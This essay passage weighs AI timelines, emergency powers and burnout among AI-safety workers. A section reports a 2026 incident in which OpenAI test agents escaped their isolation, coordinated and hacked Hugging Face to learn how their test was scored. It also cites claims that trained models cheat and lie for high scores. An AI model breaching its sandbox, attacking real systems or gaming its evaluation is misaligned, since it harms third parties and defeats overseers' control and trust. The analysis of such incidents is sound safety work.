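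Their main reason for the change in November was a report by METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The researchers concluded that AI progress there was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI alone accounts for a 1.7-fold speed-up. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of that below 4 per cent.

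Outsiders can't easily check METR's conclusion because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. OpenAI has since published richer data about its own research and found only a small increase on a similar measure. The technologist Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in real research than the influential forecasts predict, and that the gap is growing.

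The slower forecasters have a poor recent record too. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the last 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how long a software task AI could complete with 80 per cent success by the end of 2026. The median expert answered 3.4 hours. METR announced a result of 3.1 hours before the survey closed. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, 80,000 Hours' review of five kinds of expert forecast, concludes that none seems especially reliable.

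### Late and abrupt, or gradual throughout?

People who say that transformative AI will arrive slowly may mean that it will arrive abruptly after decades of modest change, or that it will change society gradually, with no single year that stands out.

If transformative AI arrives late and abruptly, people will have a long warning followed by a short acute risk period, a term writers on AI risk use for the limited period in which AI could cause an irreversible catastrophe. Even someone who thinks emergencies must be sudden and short could call that period an emergency. The decades before it are more like the asteroid that is fifty years away, and whether they count as an emergency depends on how long the preparations take.

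The fear of exceptional politics is well founded for the acute period. A government with a few weeks to deal with a dangerous AI system might have no time to pass a law, which gives it a better case for emergency powers than any climate minister has. Voters and judges would also have less time to stop it from misusing those powers. The long warning would help, because a parliament could decide years in advance who may order a shutdown, for how long, and who reviews the order.

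People can tire of warnings that go on for years, especially if forecasters keep naming dates. Lifland and colleagues put 2027 in the full title of their November update. If 2027 passes without the rapid self-improvement they expect, some readers will conclude that they exaggerated. But their forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development, so a successful slowdown would look much like a false alarm to anyone who remembered only the date.

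Three accounts of gradual change lead to different answers. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by AI, with an "accumulative" one. In the second type, smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance, insecure computer systems and economic disruption weaken a society over many years, until it collapses after a shock it would once have survived.

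Critics who want emergencies to be sudden would count the final shock as an emergency but not the years of weakening before it, when people could still have acted. Calhoun made this point about strokes and the plaque that causes them. But the political critique applies strongly, because weak institutions are part of the danger, and a government that suspended ordinary procedures to deal with it could weaken them further. Alarm would also be hard to sustain, since people could get used to each harm before the next arrived.

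*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control without any AI seizing it. Governments and companies look after people partly because they need their work, taxes and cooperation. If AI does the work, that need weakens, and people could slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state until they can't get it back.

A gradual loss of people's influence comes closest to meeting the requirements for a long emergency, because people would keep losing some of their chance to act over several decades. Citizens whose strikes no longer mattered would also take longer to win any reform, so the time needed to act would grow while the time left to act shrank. Emergency powers would be a particularly bad remedy, since they would strengthen a state that already depended less on its citizens. Exhaustion is a smaller worry, because protecting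 people's influence through laws and voting rules requires little of most people from day to day. Getting them interested in the problem may be harder than keeping them from tiring of it.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that even very capable AI will take decades to transform the economy, because companies, hospitals and regulators adopt new methods slowly, as factories did with electricity. They see no need for emergency thinking. They want governments to make society more resilient, and they oppose drastic measures such as limiting powerful AI to a few organizations. If they are right, all three critiques apply. AI would be a permanent risk like fire, which a good fire service can manage, and treating it as an emergency would tire people out and risk bad policy for little benefit.

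The Forecasting Research Institute's panel partly supports them. Experts thought the most likely outcome for 2040, at 35 per cent, was that AI would matter about as much as electricity. But they gave another 35 per cent to something bigger, comparable to agriculture or the rise of humans. Adoption is also already fast inside AI companies. Mother Jones reports that many OpenAI employees use AI resources worth tens of thousands of dollars a day. If AI companies can automate their own research quickly, slow adoption in hospitals won't necessarily slow the technology down.

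### A fifteen-year job with an unknown deadline

The ratio of reaction time to intervention time, τ/T, can be applied to AI, though the faults described earlier remain. Suppose that it would take 15 years to develop reliable ways to control AI systems, train inspectors, and reach an agreement between the main countries, and that these safeguards would be too late if they weren't ready when transformative AI arrived. All the numbers in this table are invented.

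| Invented case | τ | T | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI arrives in 30 years | 15 years | 30 years | 0.50 |
| AI arrives in 20 years | 15 years | 20 years | 0.75 |
| AI arrives in 5 years | 15 years | 5 years | 3.00 |

Nobody knows which row is correct. Suppose there is a 25 per cent chance that AI arrives in 5 years and a 75 per cent chance that it takes 30. The median forecast is 30 years, which leaves 15 years to spare. The average is just under 24 years, and using that for T gives a U of about 0.63. By either measure there seems to be enough time, but there is a 25 per cent chance that people already have too little. That chance is a reason to act now, even though waiting would probably be safe.

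It is less obvious what they should hurry to do. If AI could arrive only in 5 or 30 years, there would be no rush to start the fifteen-year programme, because people couldn't finish it in 5 years and could wait a decade and still finish it in 30. The urgent work is whatever would help if AI arrives early, such as designing a rougher set of safeguards or agreeing to slow AI down. If the rougher safeguards took 8 years and an agreement delayed AI until year 10, U would be 8 ÷ 10, or 0.8. Neither measure would be enough alone, because U would be 1.6 with only the rougher safeguards (8 ÷ 5) and 1.5 with only the delay (15 ÷ 10).

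Real forecasts are spread over many dates, which makes the full programme urgent as well. If AI were equally likely to arrive at any time between 5 and 30 years from now, a fifteen-year programme started today would have a 40 per cent chance of finishing too late. Each year of delay would raise that chance by 4 percentage points, even though no single year would be the last chance to start.

The same reasoning works with the Forecasting Research Institute's dates. If there is an 80 per cent chance of AGI this century, and a 25 per cent chance that AGI comes by 2039 if it comes this century, then the chance of AGI within 13 years is about 20 per cent. So even on this slow forecast, a fifteen-year programme that started now would have at least a one-in-five chance of finishing after AGI had arrived. This figure is rough because it combines two medians. AGI could also exist for some time before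 a catastrophe became unavoidable.

A 20 per cent chance of an early date is a good reason to start preparing now, because it is higher than most people would accept for a serious danger to their own house. There is always some chance that a disaster will come early, so this kind of argument could make anything urgent if a one-in-a-million chance were enough. A stronger objection is that a long delay would postpone the benefits of AI. In the same survey, 57.5 per cent of experts and 69.8 per cent of superforecasters expected AI to be good for the United States over the next 20 years. Stopping AI development for decades therefore needs more justification than a 20 per cent chance of an early date.

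In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher arriving in 2027 at somewhat below half. He says a plan is bad if it needs more time than that, or if it has no fallback in case AI takes longer. This is sensible but difficult to follow, because the same people are needed to prepare for both cases. For example, a researcher who spends 2027 on a quick fix can't spend that time training the inspectors a country might need in 2040.

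### Does the danger ever end?

AI safety researchers often ask one another, "What are your timelines?" Stephen Casper, one of these researchers, argued in 2025 that the question assumes there will be a critical moment when humanity either succeeds or fails. He thinks transformative challenges usually unfold as a series of developments. He expects AI safety to be a "neverending, unsexy struggle", in which people build governments' capacity, make companies more transparent and prepare for disasters.

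He mainly compares AI to nuclear technology. Engineers have largely solved the technical problem, since reactors reliably make electricity and bombs reliably destroy cities when people want them to. But the world is still in danger of nuclear war, for political reasons. He argues that AI systems that do exactly what their operators intend could likewise cause a catastrophe, either because the operators are reckless or malicious, or through complicated effects on society that nobody intended. He thinks one group is unlikely to keep control of AI, because powerful technologies have always spread.

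A reader replied that this makes little sense if people build AI that is far more competent than humans. If they can control it or align it with their goals, it will help them solve many of the coordination problems that institutions struggle with today. If they can't, humans will no longer decide anything. The reader therefore expected a pivotal period of "at most a few decades", after which people alive today will have little influence over the outcome.

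The reply is right that "neverending" is a strong claim about a world that might change beyond recognition. But intelligence does not remove conflicts of interest. Two governments with capable AI advisers may still want the same island, and a lack of intelligence is not why the leaders of nuclear powers have kept their missiles for so long. The reply also depends on AI far more capable than humans arriving within decades, which many forecasters doubt.

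The two views have similar implications for someone deciding what to do this year. "A few decades" is about as long as the climate emergency in the House of Commons motion, which ran to 2050, so under either view the danger will last for most of that person's career. The difference matters more for which sacrifices people can ask for. They can ask for temporary ones in good faith if the period will end, but if Casper is right, any sacrifice they ask for should be one that people can live with permanently. He also warned that anyone who thinks a small group must eventually take control can easily use that belief to justify harmful actions.

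Steven Byrnes, another researcher, objected that Casper was treating technical and institutional work as rivals. He argued that inventing safer laboratories for dangerous viruses is worthwhile even if some virologists don't use them, because someone else can work on getting them to. This seems right, and it affects the reaction time. A government can't require safeguards that don't exist. If safe methods take ten years to invent and then five more to enforce, the response takes fifteen years. Training the inspectors before the methods are finished could shorten that.

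In an earlier essay, Casper argued that the acute risk period would end only if the institutions that control transformative AI formed a stable regime. They would need to aim at a good future, keep their AI aligned, avoid being overthrown or corrupted, and keep the technology from anyone who would use it to cause havoc. On this view, building one safe system doesn't end the danger, because someone else can build an unsafe one the following year.

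This exit condition is worrying. Nobody can check whether a regime is benevolent the way they can check New York's vacancy rate, and the regime's leaders would be the least reliable judges. The condition also ends the emergency by giving some group exclusive control over an extremely powerful technology for as long as the technology exists. That is close to what critics mean by permanent emergency powers, even if everyone stops calling it an emergency.

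A critic of that essay suggested a more modest goal. Many technologies could one day make irreversible destruction easy, so the problem of governing them is not specific to AI. If people solve alignment, they gain an unknown amount of time before the next danger, and politics may change a good deal in the meantime. On this view, the emergency would end when people had gained enough time for ordinary politics to deal with what remained. That is still hard to measure, but it doesn't require anyone to design a perfect and permanent government first.

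### How AI differs from climate change

There is no agreed physical measure of how close AI is to causing a catastrophe. Climate scientists can estimate how much warming each tonne of carbon dioxide causes, and governments can count the tonnes. AI researchers measure how long a task a system can complete or how much it speeds up their work, but these are measures of capability rather than harm. The different findings at Anthropic and OpenAI suggest that the measures are also inconsistent. Some of the data belong to companies that prefer not to publish them.

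No one can calculate an AI equivalent of the carbon budget, or name a target like net zero that would show when the danger had stopped growing. This makes both missed warnings and false alarms more likely. To end an AI emergency, a government would have to choose some other test, such as whether inspectors could stop a dangerous training run before it finished.

AI may also speed up its own development. METR's best guess for Anthropic was that progress had doubled in speed, though its researchers would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. Suppose that transformative AI was 20 years away at the old pace and the whole field now moved twice as fast. It would arrive in 10 years, and U for a 15-year programme of safeguards would rise from 0.75 to 1.5. Speedups of 1.3 to 3 times would put U between about 1 and 2.25.

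AI might speed up the safeguards too. If 5 of the 15 years were research and AI halved that time, the programme would take 12.5 years and U would be 1.25. This would help, but most of the programme is training, negotiation and legislation, and there is no sign so far that AI will halve the time parliaments take. The climate also has feedbacks, such as thawing permafrost, but they are unlikely to halve the time remaining within a year or two.

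AI progress may not keep accelerating. Mother Jones notes that recent progress has depended on huge amounts of money and computing power, which investors may stop supplying. Governments have less reason to hope that climate change will slow by itself, because carbon dioxide will stay in the atmosphere whatever investors do.

Finally, only a few companies build the most advanced AI, while nearly everyone causes some emissions. If those companies stopped training new models tomorrow, most people would notice little difference, whereas nobody could heat a city or harvest a wheat crop next week without fossil fuels. This means that people can extend the intervention time for AI much more easily, at least in principle. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. A pause would also avoid much of the exhaustion that worries critics of climate emergencies,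 because it would ask for no daily sacrifice from the public. (The people who work on AI risk are another matter.)

But the number of companies may not stay small. Lifland and colleagues warn that if an American company trained a superhuman AI researcher soon, China could probably steal the recipe for it. Casper expects the technology to spread in any case. So slowing AI may become harder, which is another reason to decide early whether to do it.

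### The attack on Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 shows how an acute emergency can occur within a longer problem. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a large group of AI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of the agents joined the attack, which seems to have been mainly an attempt to find out how the test was scored.

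The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th, and OpenAI worked out on the 20th, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had probably been responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). If the agents had been trying to do irreversible damage, OpenAI would have responded too late to prevent it.

OpenAI later paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Even critics of long emergencies could accept this kind of emergency measure, because it was a short, limited departure from normal work in response to a specific event. It was also voluntary, and the company that had caused the trouble decided what to pause and when to resume.

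The incident ended within days, but the tendency behind it persisted. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) argues that current training methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. He thinks nobody can yet count on any of the proposed fixes. Christiano helped to invent one of the main training methods and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he was speaking for himself.

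He also thinks the attack followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, except mainly that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome or aim to take full control. A sceptic will rightly say that those two features define a takeover, and that a burglar who breaks in to read the answers to a test is a long way from overthrowing the government. But the agents still coordinated on a large scale against a real company without anyone telling them to. This is a good reason to take the next incident more seriously, though it is little evidence of how soon a catastrophe could follow.

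Christiano's answer is much more alarming. He thinks an out-of-control group of AI systems could try to overthrow a government as early as next year, and might succeed. According to Mother Jones, this is an outlying view even among people who worry about such risks, most of whom think the danger is more likely to be a few years away than a few months. But people who reject his date can still accept his advice to slow down until companies and governments have the security and rules they would need to stop safely later.

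The pause could do little about a problem of this kind. Stopping for two weeks gives engineers time to repair a faulty test, but it doesn't fix the underlying problem. If companies return to the same training methods after each incident, they may come to treat incidents as routine while the systems become more capable. As with the progressive diseases discussed earlier, a period without dramatic incidents would not show that the treatment was working.

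### Has any government claimed emergency powers over AI?

No government appears to have declared an emergency because AI systems might themselves cause a catastrophe. The US response has so far consisted of state laws, agreements with the White House and arguments in Congress, according to Mother Jones. Independent inspectors can enter an AI company only if the company lets them. Anthropic has said it will give six METR staff access similar to its employees', but it could presumably withdraw this. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a later survey that asked when a major government would restrict the release of an AI model. Such a restriction would be a much milder step than declaring an emergency.

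In August 2023, however, President Biden declared an emergency that involves AI. He used IEEPA, the law behind the sanctions on Iran, to restrict some American investment in Chinese AI, advanced chips and quantum technology. His executive order, *Addressing United States Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products in Countries of Concern* (2023), treated a rival country's progress in these technologies as the threat. It did not give him the power to stop an American company from training a dangerous model.

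A president who believed that the country was about to lose an AI race with China could declare an emergency to speed AI up, for example by setting aside planning rules for power stations and data centres. The people who now call for an emergency response to AI risk may hope to slow AI down, but they would have no control over whether a government declared an emergency for that purpose or to speed AI up.

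The case for emergency powers also depends much more on the forecasts than the case for urgency does. If a parliament needs a year to pass a law and AI will begin to automate its own development in 2027, there may not be enough time for ordinary legislation, even if lawmakers start at once. If AGI is more likely to arrive around 2050, a fifteen-year programme of safeguards could still be urgent today, but lawmakers would have time to debate it, pass it and correct their mistakes. Gallarati's objection to using emergency powers to get around an unwilling parliament would then apply to AI too.

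## How hard should people work on a danger that may last for decades?

A person who works on AI risk has to decide each evening whether to go home or skip sleep to finish a report, and she may believe that a great deal depends on the report. If the danger lasts for thirty years, she will face this choice thousands of times.

*What should you change in response to an "emergency"?* (Anna Salamon, 2022) suggests a possible way to decide how hard to work on a lasting danger. Salamon, who has been involved in AI safety since about 2008, kept meeting people who had put parts of their normal lives on hold because AI was an emergency. She wanted them to think about which parts to put on hold, and for how long.

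### Borrowing from the future

Her first principle is that the time-scale matters. People can get more done for a while by skipping meals and sleep, running up debts or calling in favours from friends, but all of these leave them able to do less later. Staying up may make sense if everything depends on the next five hours, but if it depends on the next year, a person will probably get more done by going to bed. In a long emergency, her life should therefore look mostly normal.

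Second, how hard people should work depends on how well they know what would help. Someone who will lose her home unless she pays the mortgage may be right to take a mind-numbing job with long hours, because she knows the money will solve the problem. Someone who doesn't know what would help should be slower to give up her health, friends and curiosity, since these are more likely to help than whatever she would get in exchange.

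Salamon wrote that she would not be too surprised if the most dangerous period came within a couple of years, or in more than thirty. Her case against burnout rests more on the second principle than on the chance of a long wait, because she thinks nobody has an accurate map of how to make AI safe. She suspects that many people who are exhausting themselves on a particular plan would contribute at least as much by building up general abilities, even over five years. So a shorter forecast weakens her case only a little, and it would weaken much more if researchers found out what works.

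One reader, Ben Pace, objected that people don't spend most of their free time building abilities, but watch videos, text their friends and try to raise their status. He has a point, though an evening of television may still help someone think clearly the next morning.

Salamon does not want people to ignore emergencies. She thinks a danger can work as a wake-up call, as a brush with death sometimes does, and lead people to drop stale obligations, make friends now instead of later, or try research that might surprise them. She distinguishes this from depletion by looking at what happens to people's long-term abilities. People who have woken up tend to exercise, keep their houses in order and take an interest in new things, while people who are becoming depleted live on stimulants and say they have no time to read a textbook.

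Her evidence that concern about AI makes people lose their hobbies and intellectual interests is anecdotal. When a reader asked how many cases she knew of, she could easily recall five people who had volunteered something like this, and she was partly guessing about roughly twenty more.

### Is some burnout worth it?

Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied that a high level of burnout might be acceptable. Some people are good enough to hire if they work obsessively for 60 hours a week but not if they work 35. He thought, without much confidence, that such a person might do the most good by trying 60 hours and giving up if she burned out, especially if many more people were about to join the field, because her work would then be worth more now than later.

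How hard people should work depends on whether they gain more work by sprinting than they lose while recovering. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a researcher does 30 per cent more than usual for 6 months, which gains her 1.8 months of work. If she then needs 12 months to recover and does 20 per cent less in that time, she loses 2.4 months of work and ends up 0.6 months behind.

| When the outcome becomes final | Gained (months of work) | Lost so far | Net |
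|---|---|---|---|
| After 6 months | 1.8 | 0 | +1.8 |
| After 12 months | 1.8 | 1.2 | +0.6 |
| After 15 months | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| After 18 months or more | 1.8 | 2.4 | −0.6 |

The sprint is worthwhile only if her work after the fifteenth month can't affect the outcome. If she repeated the cycle for twenty years, she would lose about eight months of work.

She doesn't need to be sure that the end is near. She breaks even if there is a 25 per cent chance that the outcome becomes final just as her sprint ends, and otherwise it is years away, because 0.25 × 1.8 equals 0.75 × 0.6. But the 25 per cent chance has to be within six months, which is a much stronger claim than a 25 per cent chance within ten years.

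The same calculation can include Shlegeris's point about new recruits. If a month of a researcher's work during the recovery is worth less than three-quarters of a month during the sprint, the sprint is worthwhile however distant the outcome is. Salamon doubts that work loses value that fast, because a researcher who stays healthy also gets better at her job. In 2009 Salamon told herself that she needed to work hard for only five years, or perhaps ten, because others would then make her contribution negligible, but thirteen years later she still thought it mattered.

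Salamon also denies that people who can't manage 60 hours a week are useless. No single project accounts for most of what matters, and an employer who turns them down can hire someone nearly as good, while they find something worthwhile to do elsewhere. AI safety research is also still confused enough to need people who notice when a project has stopped making sense, and she expects people who average 35 hours to notice this more than those who average 60.

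But she agrees that if everything depended on one engineering project over the next year or two, people who worked obsessively would probably produce more. So she and Shlegeris disagree more about what the work is like than about burnout. His description fits a team that has to repair a known security hole by Friday, while hers fits a researcher who isn't sure which problem to work on.

### One life or two

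Rob Bensinger, another reader, liked the essay but thought it came too close to treating AI and daily life as separate worlds. He wrote that parents who want their children to go to college should save for the fees and also try to prevent AI from killing the children before then. He added that many people need the opposite advice, because they ask too little of themselves and could do harder things without breaking down.

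Salamon agreed that there is only one world and that many people underestimate what they can do. She thinks these are often the same people who burn themselves out, though. She also doubted that people can put off their deepest wishes just because they have a good argument for it. In about 2016 she wanted a child but decided to wait, because she thought AI might come soon and that she could help. She questioned her feelings carefully, and most of the friends she consulted thought she seemed fine. After a while she fell into a "sort of bleached out depression" in which she found it hard to care about anything, including the work.

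Bensinger said that this moved him towards her view about having children. It is one person's experience, and others may postpone a family without becoming depressed. Still, it shows a harm that the sum leaves out. Unlike a tired researcher, who can catch up on sleep, someone who puts off having children for ten years may not get another chance.

Long hours may not be the main cause of burnout. Pace blamed bad working conditions, and promises of support and community that turned out to be false. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety* reports a programme manager's suggestion that people burn out even without working the longest hours, because the moral stakes make it hard to stop thinking about work. In the San Francisco Bay Area, a researcher may hear about AI safety over lunch and go home to housemates who work on AI. Finishing work at six would help her only if she could spend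 the evening away from talk of AI.

### The case for stopping to think in 2028

In *Consider chilling out in 2028* (June 2025), Michael "Valentine" Smith, a co-founder of the rationality-training organisation CFAR, suggested that people should pause and rethink their focus on doom if the situation in January 2028 felt basically the same as when he wrote. He compared this to a stop-loss order, an investor's standing instruction to sell if a price falls to a certain level.

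Smith thinks it makes sense to frighten people whose house is on fire. But if the house is sinking into quicksand over several decades and nobody can save it quickly, he thinks fear exhausts them without making them safer. He has also seen frightened people deceive others and excuse bad behaviour because they thought the stakes were high.

He suspects that some of the alarm about AI comes from private distress, perhaps from early childhood. He admits that this may be wrong and would be hard to disprove. Even if it were true of many people, we would learn little from it about AI, because anxious people can still be right about a danger.

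Critics objected mainly to the date. One replied that most people he knew with fairly short forecasts thought 2032 to 2037 was the most likely period, so an uneventful 2028 would hardly count against those forecasts. Another wanted people to rest more now and "sprint harder as the end gets near", with a few always sprinting in case the end came early. On this view, sprinting until 2028 and then resting would be backwards. Smith agreed. He had not thought resting now was a real option and had not known how many forecasts fell in the 2030s.

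Others doubted that people can choose their pace so freely. One commenter had worked 50 to 70 hours a week for years and said he would work about as hard if AI were fifteen years further off, because he enjoyed the work and his pace depended on outside deadlines. A reader urged him to take more holiday, arguing that he would get as much done with two extra weeks off if they made him just over 4 per cent more productive. Nobody produced strong evidence about the best number of hours.

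Smith's date of January 2028 is little more than a year away, and the situation feels different than it did in June 2025. Since then, OpenAI's agents have attacked a real company, and METR has reported much faster progress inside Anthropic. Smith's condition will probably not be met, so we are unlikely to know by then whether the alarm was exhausting people for nothing.

### Can anyone tell when the end is near?

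Resting now and sprinting later works only if people can tell when to start sprinting. In the invented calculation, the researcher has to start within 15 months of the end. Forecasts are much less precise than that. Kokotajlo moved his median by more than a year in a single update, and *Thomas Kwa's Shortform* points out that changing one poorly known number in the AI Futures Project's model can move the predicted arrival of an automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

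*Slowing AI* lists reasons why work done near the end could be especially valuable. More powerful models could help with safety research, and governments might be trying harder to act. But many of these advantages depend on people realising that they are near the end, and those who don't realise it may still be resting when the end comes.

It may be easier to see that the end is not near. One reply to Smith suggested watching whether companies commit to building much larger computing systems for training in 2027 and 2028. If they don't, progress will probably slow. People can also rehearse their response to a breakthrough. A contributor to *How do we prepare for final crunch time* recommends occasionally imagining that a company has announced one and working out what to do. The exercise takes an afternoon and could prevent weeks of confusion.

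A better approach is to plan around when people can intervene rather than when disaster is due, as one campaigner for a pause in AI development argues. AI could cause many harms, which will arrive at different speeds, and some will be reversible. The woman with the tumour had to plan in the same way.

If a parliament will vote on an AI bill in March, the people drafting amendments have a good reason to work long hours in February, whether transformative AI comes in 2028 or 2050. They can then take April off. A long emergency can contain many short deadlines like this, which are far easier to predict than the end of the emergency.

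The same campaigner's estimate of the chance of the worst outcomes had risen from between 20 and 40 per cent to about 60. She attributed the rise partly to real events, but mainly to feeling scared and powerless every day. People who decide how much to work based on their own estimates of the danger could get caught in a loop, where fear raises their estimate and they then take the higher estimate as a reason to be more afraid.

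The most useful work also depends on when advanced AI arrives. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* says that detailed plans using existing safety techniques matter most if AI comes soon, while supporting junior politicians, who may hold higher office later, is more valuable if AI comes in 2035 or 2045. Someone supporting a junior politician gains little from a six-month sprint, because the politician will still need her help in ten years.

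### Crying wolf about AI

In 2023, after many leading AI scientists and company heads had warned publicly about extinction, some people who shared their concern worried that the warnings had persuaded the public too soon. If by 2028 AI had brought large benefits and some ordinary harms but no catastrophe, the public might remember the alarm as silly just as the most dangerous period was beginning, and politicians who had risked their reputations once might not do so again. The people with this worry wanted campaigners to make clear that the danger could well be more than a decade away, and to explain why some choices still had to be made now.

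Others answered that AI would keep doing impressive things, so nobody would dismiss it as a fad. Events since then have largely supported them. But people can be impressed by a technology and still think it harmless. If they use it happily every day for ten years, they may trust it more than they trust the people who warned them.

The risk is greatest when a warning includes a year. *AI 2027* said in a footnote on its front page that its authors' median forecasts were somewhat later than 2027, and one of them told Smith in 2025 that he had moved his median to the end of 2028. Most people will remember the title and not the footnote. Smith also doubts that the public knows what to do with a 10 per cent chance of disaster, since people tend to treat it as either nothing or a certainty.

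*What happens if we have another AI winter* predicts that opponents of regulation will use each failed forecast against the whole field, but it still advises people to prepare for AGI by 2030. These positions are compatible. A town can prepare for a flood this spring without announcing that one will come, though it may raise less money without the announcement.

### An argument for trying less hard

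Elias Schmied (2026), in *A simple argument for trying less hard*, argues that people who try to improve the long-term future should, other things being equal, try less hard, even if they aren't at risk of burnout. They often can't be sure that they are doing more good than harm. Safety research can speed up AI, activism can turn people against its cause, and people worried about AI risk contributed to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. So people doing this work need to judge it carefully. But the harder they push towards a goal, the more they distort the evidence to justify it and the less time they have to question it.

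Schmied thinks his argument goes further than Salamon's. He reads her as assuming that good safety work exists and that people need slack to find it, whereas he doubts that anyone can easily tell whether a given piece of work helps at all. He admits that he doesn't know how much weight to give his argument, and that reasons for trying harder might outweigh it.

One reader suggested that individuals can be biased as long as the group reasons well, as in a court where each lawyer argues for one side. Schmied replied that nobody gets direct feedback about their effect on the distant future, so bad ideas can survive for a long time. The reader also pointed out that doing less isn't a neutral choice. Schmied agreed, and said his argument was one consideration among many.

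The weak point is the claim that effort distorts judgement, which Schmied calls well known in psychology without citing a study. *Burning out*, a language-model researcher's account of his own overwork, offers some support, since he found that he became less creative and worse at spotting technical dead ends. But he was describing exhaustion, and people can be too attached to a project even when they are rested. A review twice a year by a colleague with no stake in the project might help more than going home an hour earlier.

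### What faster progress changes

By the spring of 2026, Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time* said that crunch time was "arguably here now". If so, Salamon's first principle allows more borrowing from the future than it did in 2022, but her second allows more only where people have learned what to do. An engineer who knows how to stop test agents from reaching the internet therefore has a better reason to work late than a researcher looking for a training method that doesn't teach models to cheat. Christiano thinks nobody can yet count on any of the proposed fixes for that problem.

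Even if the forecast for 2027 is correct, this is not a good time for everyone to sprint. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives late that year, people's best chance to influence what happens may come in the months that follow. A human researcher who had worked at her limit through the first half of 2027 would still be recovering then.
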